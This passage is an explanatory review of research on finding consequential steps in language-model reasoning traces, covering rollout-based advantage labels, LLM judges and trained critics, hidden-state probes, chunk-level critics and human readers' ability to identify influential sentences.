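A step at a boundary counts as consequential if it passes two more tests. The jump must have at least a 95% probability of being larger than 0.1 in either direction, and the data must place it at exactly one step. Of 17,310 boundaries across all the models, 10,061 passed the first test and 7,563 passed both. The median jump among these was about 0.31. When the researchers selected steps using half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half, the check confirmed 97% to 99% of the steps.

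In exchange for this reliability, the procedure misses smaller and briefer changes. In simulations, it found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of those of 0.15. Every stretch must contain at least two prefixes, so the procedure would miss the slip in the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5, which the model corrects in the next step. It can also attribute a gradual change to a single step. When the simulated value climbed steadily over five steps, the procedure labelled a step as consequential 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs occur in 4% to 13% of traces, depending on the model.

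### Scoring a ranking of steps

The researchers tested four Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received the problem, the correct answer, the complete response and one step from it, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Having the response's ending should have made the task easier.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using rollout data from five of the problem sets to train them to predict the value after each step. The estimated advantage of a step was the difference between neighbouring predictions. They tested the critics on responses held out from training and on the sixth set, AMC 23, which comes from another American competition.

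In the main test, on responses by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. A judge that called every step unimportant would be about 98% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and checked how close to the top the consequential ones were.

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. As the judge flags more steps, moving down its ranking, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the whole ranking and is roughly the average of the precision measured at each consequential step. The table shows three invented rankings of 200 steps, four of them consequential.

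| Positions of the consequential steps | Precision at each position | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 5, 15, 60 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 10, 25, 50, 80 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.07 |

Over many steps, a random ranking scores about the same as the share of consequential steps, which is 0.02 here.

Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1.00, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate a realistic maximum, the researchers split each prefix's rollouts into two halves. They ranked the steps by the advantages estimated from one half and scored this ranking against labels from the other. It scored about 0.6, which they call the noise ceiling.

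The term "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because the ranking behind it is also noisy. With 25 rollouts per prefix, an advantage can have a standard error of 0.14, so a judge that knew the true advantages could score above the ceiling, and the critics did exceed it on a few measures. The 0.6 is best understood as the score of a second, smaller set of rollouts.

### Good at wrong answers, poor at right ones

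The table gives the scores for held-out responses by the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Who ranked the steps | Responses | Score | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Wrong answers | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Right answers | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored about three times as high as the smallest judge but at about a ninth of the ceiling. When the researchers asked the judges to estimate the value at each prefix and then calculated the differences themselves, judges of every size did about as well as chance. A judge's errors in two separate estimates can easily hide the small difference between the true values.

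Training helped much more on responses with wrong answers than on those with right ones. If a critic flagged its top five of 1,000 steps in responses with wrong answers, about three would be consequential, which is close to the ceiling. In responses with right answers, typically fewer than one would be, although the ceiling there is between three and four.

The same gap appeared when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses. When the smallest model wrote them with thinking mode on, only about 0.5% of steps were consequential. Critics trained on those traces scored 0.037 to 0.066, and the ceiling was also lower, at about 0.3.

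### Three explanations for the gap

Du and colleagues suggest that final answers may inflate critics' scores on wrong responses. The step that states the answer is often consequential in those responses and is easy to recognise, so a critic could do well by flagging it without noticing what went wrong earlier. Scoring the critics again without final-answer steps would show how large this effect is.

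A second set of results gives some evidence that mistakes are no easier to spot than insights. In a response with a wrong answer, self-advantage measures how the model arrived at that answer, while ordinary advantage measures how it lost the right one. If critics spotted mistakes more easily, they should do better on wrong responses than on right ones when scored on ordinary advantage. But when Du and colleagues trained and tested critics on ordinary advantage, the critics did no better on wrong responses, relative to chance.

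That evidence isn't conclusive. On a problem the model almost never solves, the value is close to zero from the start, so even a glaring mistake has an ordinary advantage near zero. Only 0.3% to 1.2% of the steps in wrong responses were consequential by this measure, so the critics also had few examples to learn from.

The third explanation is that readers can get little information about importance from the text. The information is there in principle, because a rollout needs only the text and the model, and anyone who could work out what the model would do next could calculate a step's value exactly. But a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which is hard for a reader to know. Asking the model itself doesn't solve this, since the smallest judge was the model that wrote the responses, with thinking mode switched on, and it performed at about chance.

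On self-advantage, the 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one, which suggests that a larger critic would find little more in the text. But on ordinary advantage, scores rose with critic size from 0.028 to 0.092, and the untrained judges also improved with size, so a much stronger judge might do better. Du and colleagues didn't test a frontier model as a judge, and the models that wrote the responses had at most 8 billion parameters.

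### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal more than its text about which steps mattered. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026). They used rollouts to find the point where a wrong trace became unrecoverable, meaning that the success rate stayed at or below 10% from there to the end. They then trained probes to find the same point from the internal activity of two Qwen3 models that reason at length.

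These points tend to come late, with a median of 70% of the way through in traces by the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same fraction of the trace's length, regardless of content. A guess counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the true point, where each step was at least 400 tokens long. On 2,289 traces, the probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

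Averaging the predictions of five probes did beat the rule in one of two set-ups. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the main problem. The labels in this comparison came from 8 or 16 rollouts at every second step, and the study has no noise ceiling to show how well a perfect probe would have done. The software also often recorded a step's activity at an earlier position in the text. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' test, where the ceiling shows that the labels left plenty of room for improvement.

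Predicting whether a trace would end in a wrong answer was much easier. A simple classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back, rated a right trace above a wrong one about 77% of the time. A probe of the model's activity did so 81% of the time. The text therefore contains signs of general trouble, even if the step that caused the trouble is hard to find.

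Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, also found useful information outside the wording of failed attempts. They used three statistics of those attempts, without the text, to predict which failed problems a model could solve with more attempts and which needed a different remedy.

### Judging longer stretches

Judging a chain of thought by reading it seems to work better for long passages than for single steps. In *VinePPO* and *TPPO*, critics that estimated values fairly well were poor at comparing individual steps. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) avoided that comparison by having a critic score the model's progress after chunks of 10,000 tokens. The critic was the 4-billion-parameter model being trained, prompted to read an unfinished proof and rate its chance of success from 0 to 1. If an earlier attempt had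 succeeded, the critic could also read that solution, which made its estimates more accurate.

The trained model reached an average score of 20.6% on a set of olympiad proofs, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same credit. It matched GRPO's best score while using 2.5 times less computation to write solutions. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the best score was 16.6%.

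A critic's errors matter less over longer chunks because the value can change more between one estimate and the next. In one check, the critic's estimates for unfinished proofs were off by 0.21 on average, far too inaccurate to detect a change of 0.1 at a single sentence. But shorter chunks also give the model less new text to learn from in each update, so the critic's accuracy may not explain the whole difference between short and long chunks. Wen and colleagues also used the critic only for problems where its recent estimates had been accurate, and training went worse when they dropped this rule.

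### Human readers

Du and colleagues tested only language models. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related task in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 GSM8K problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence with the rest of the trace unchanged. If the rewritten sentence differed in meaning, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on the later one.

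Eighty participants, all with a university degree and English as their first language, answered 50 questions each. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, and showed how the rewritten sentence would begin. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. The most popular answer was correct on only 40% of the questions. Participants with a background in science or mathematics did no better than the others.

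A problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints shows why the task is hard. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though the earlier sentence that gives the distance is the more obvious choice. Without that remark, the model began by considering what it should find first.

This example also shows the limits of the test. The model could still read the distance in the problem and in the rest of the trace, so removing one mention of it changed little. Removing the remark changed what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it changed the solution. The models solved all 15 problems, so few of the sentences are likely to have affected the final answer. Levy and colleagues therefore show that people are poor at predicting how a deletion will alter a later sentence, but nobody has yet shown that people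 are as poor at finding the steps that changed the answer.

Participants also did much better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (38% correct) than on those from Qwen3-32B (21%, which is below chance). How readable a trace is may therefore depend heavily on the model that wrote it.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar mismatch without a reading test. It compared the links between steps expressed in a trace's wording, such as a conclusion drawn from an earlier result, with the influence scores that Bogdan and colleagues obtained by masking attention. On AIME traces by the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, the scores predicted these links no better, within the margin of error, than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. The masking scores are only a rough measure of influence, so the mismatch can't be attributed entirely to the text.

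### Grading reasoning by reading it

A person or model grading a trace may have to judge whether a step is correct or whether it affected the outcome. The ProcessBench results show that judges can often assess correctness from the text. But a correct, well-explained step may have had no effect on the outcome, so a grader that rewards steps for looking like breakthroughs could credit the wrong ones.

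This matters most for process reward models and other critics that learn from a judge's ratings. A judge has a reasonable basis for rating whether a step is correct, but importance ratings from even the best untrained judge in Du and colleagues' test would be mostly noise.

A trained critic can still save computation by choosing where to sample. Suppose 1,000 steps from responses with wrong answers include about 20 consequential ones. Sampling 50 rollouts at every step would require 50,000. If a critic flags five steps and researchers sample 392 rollouts before each one and 392 after, the check requires 3,920 rollouts and should confirm about three consequential steps, missing the other 17 or so. In responses with right answers, the same check would usually confirm one step at most, so explaining how a model succeeded still requires rollouts along the whole trace.
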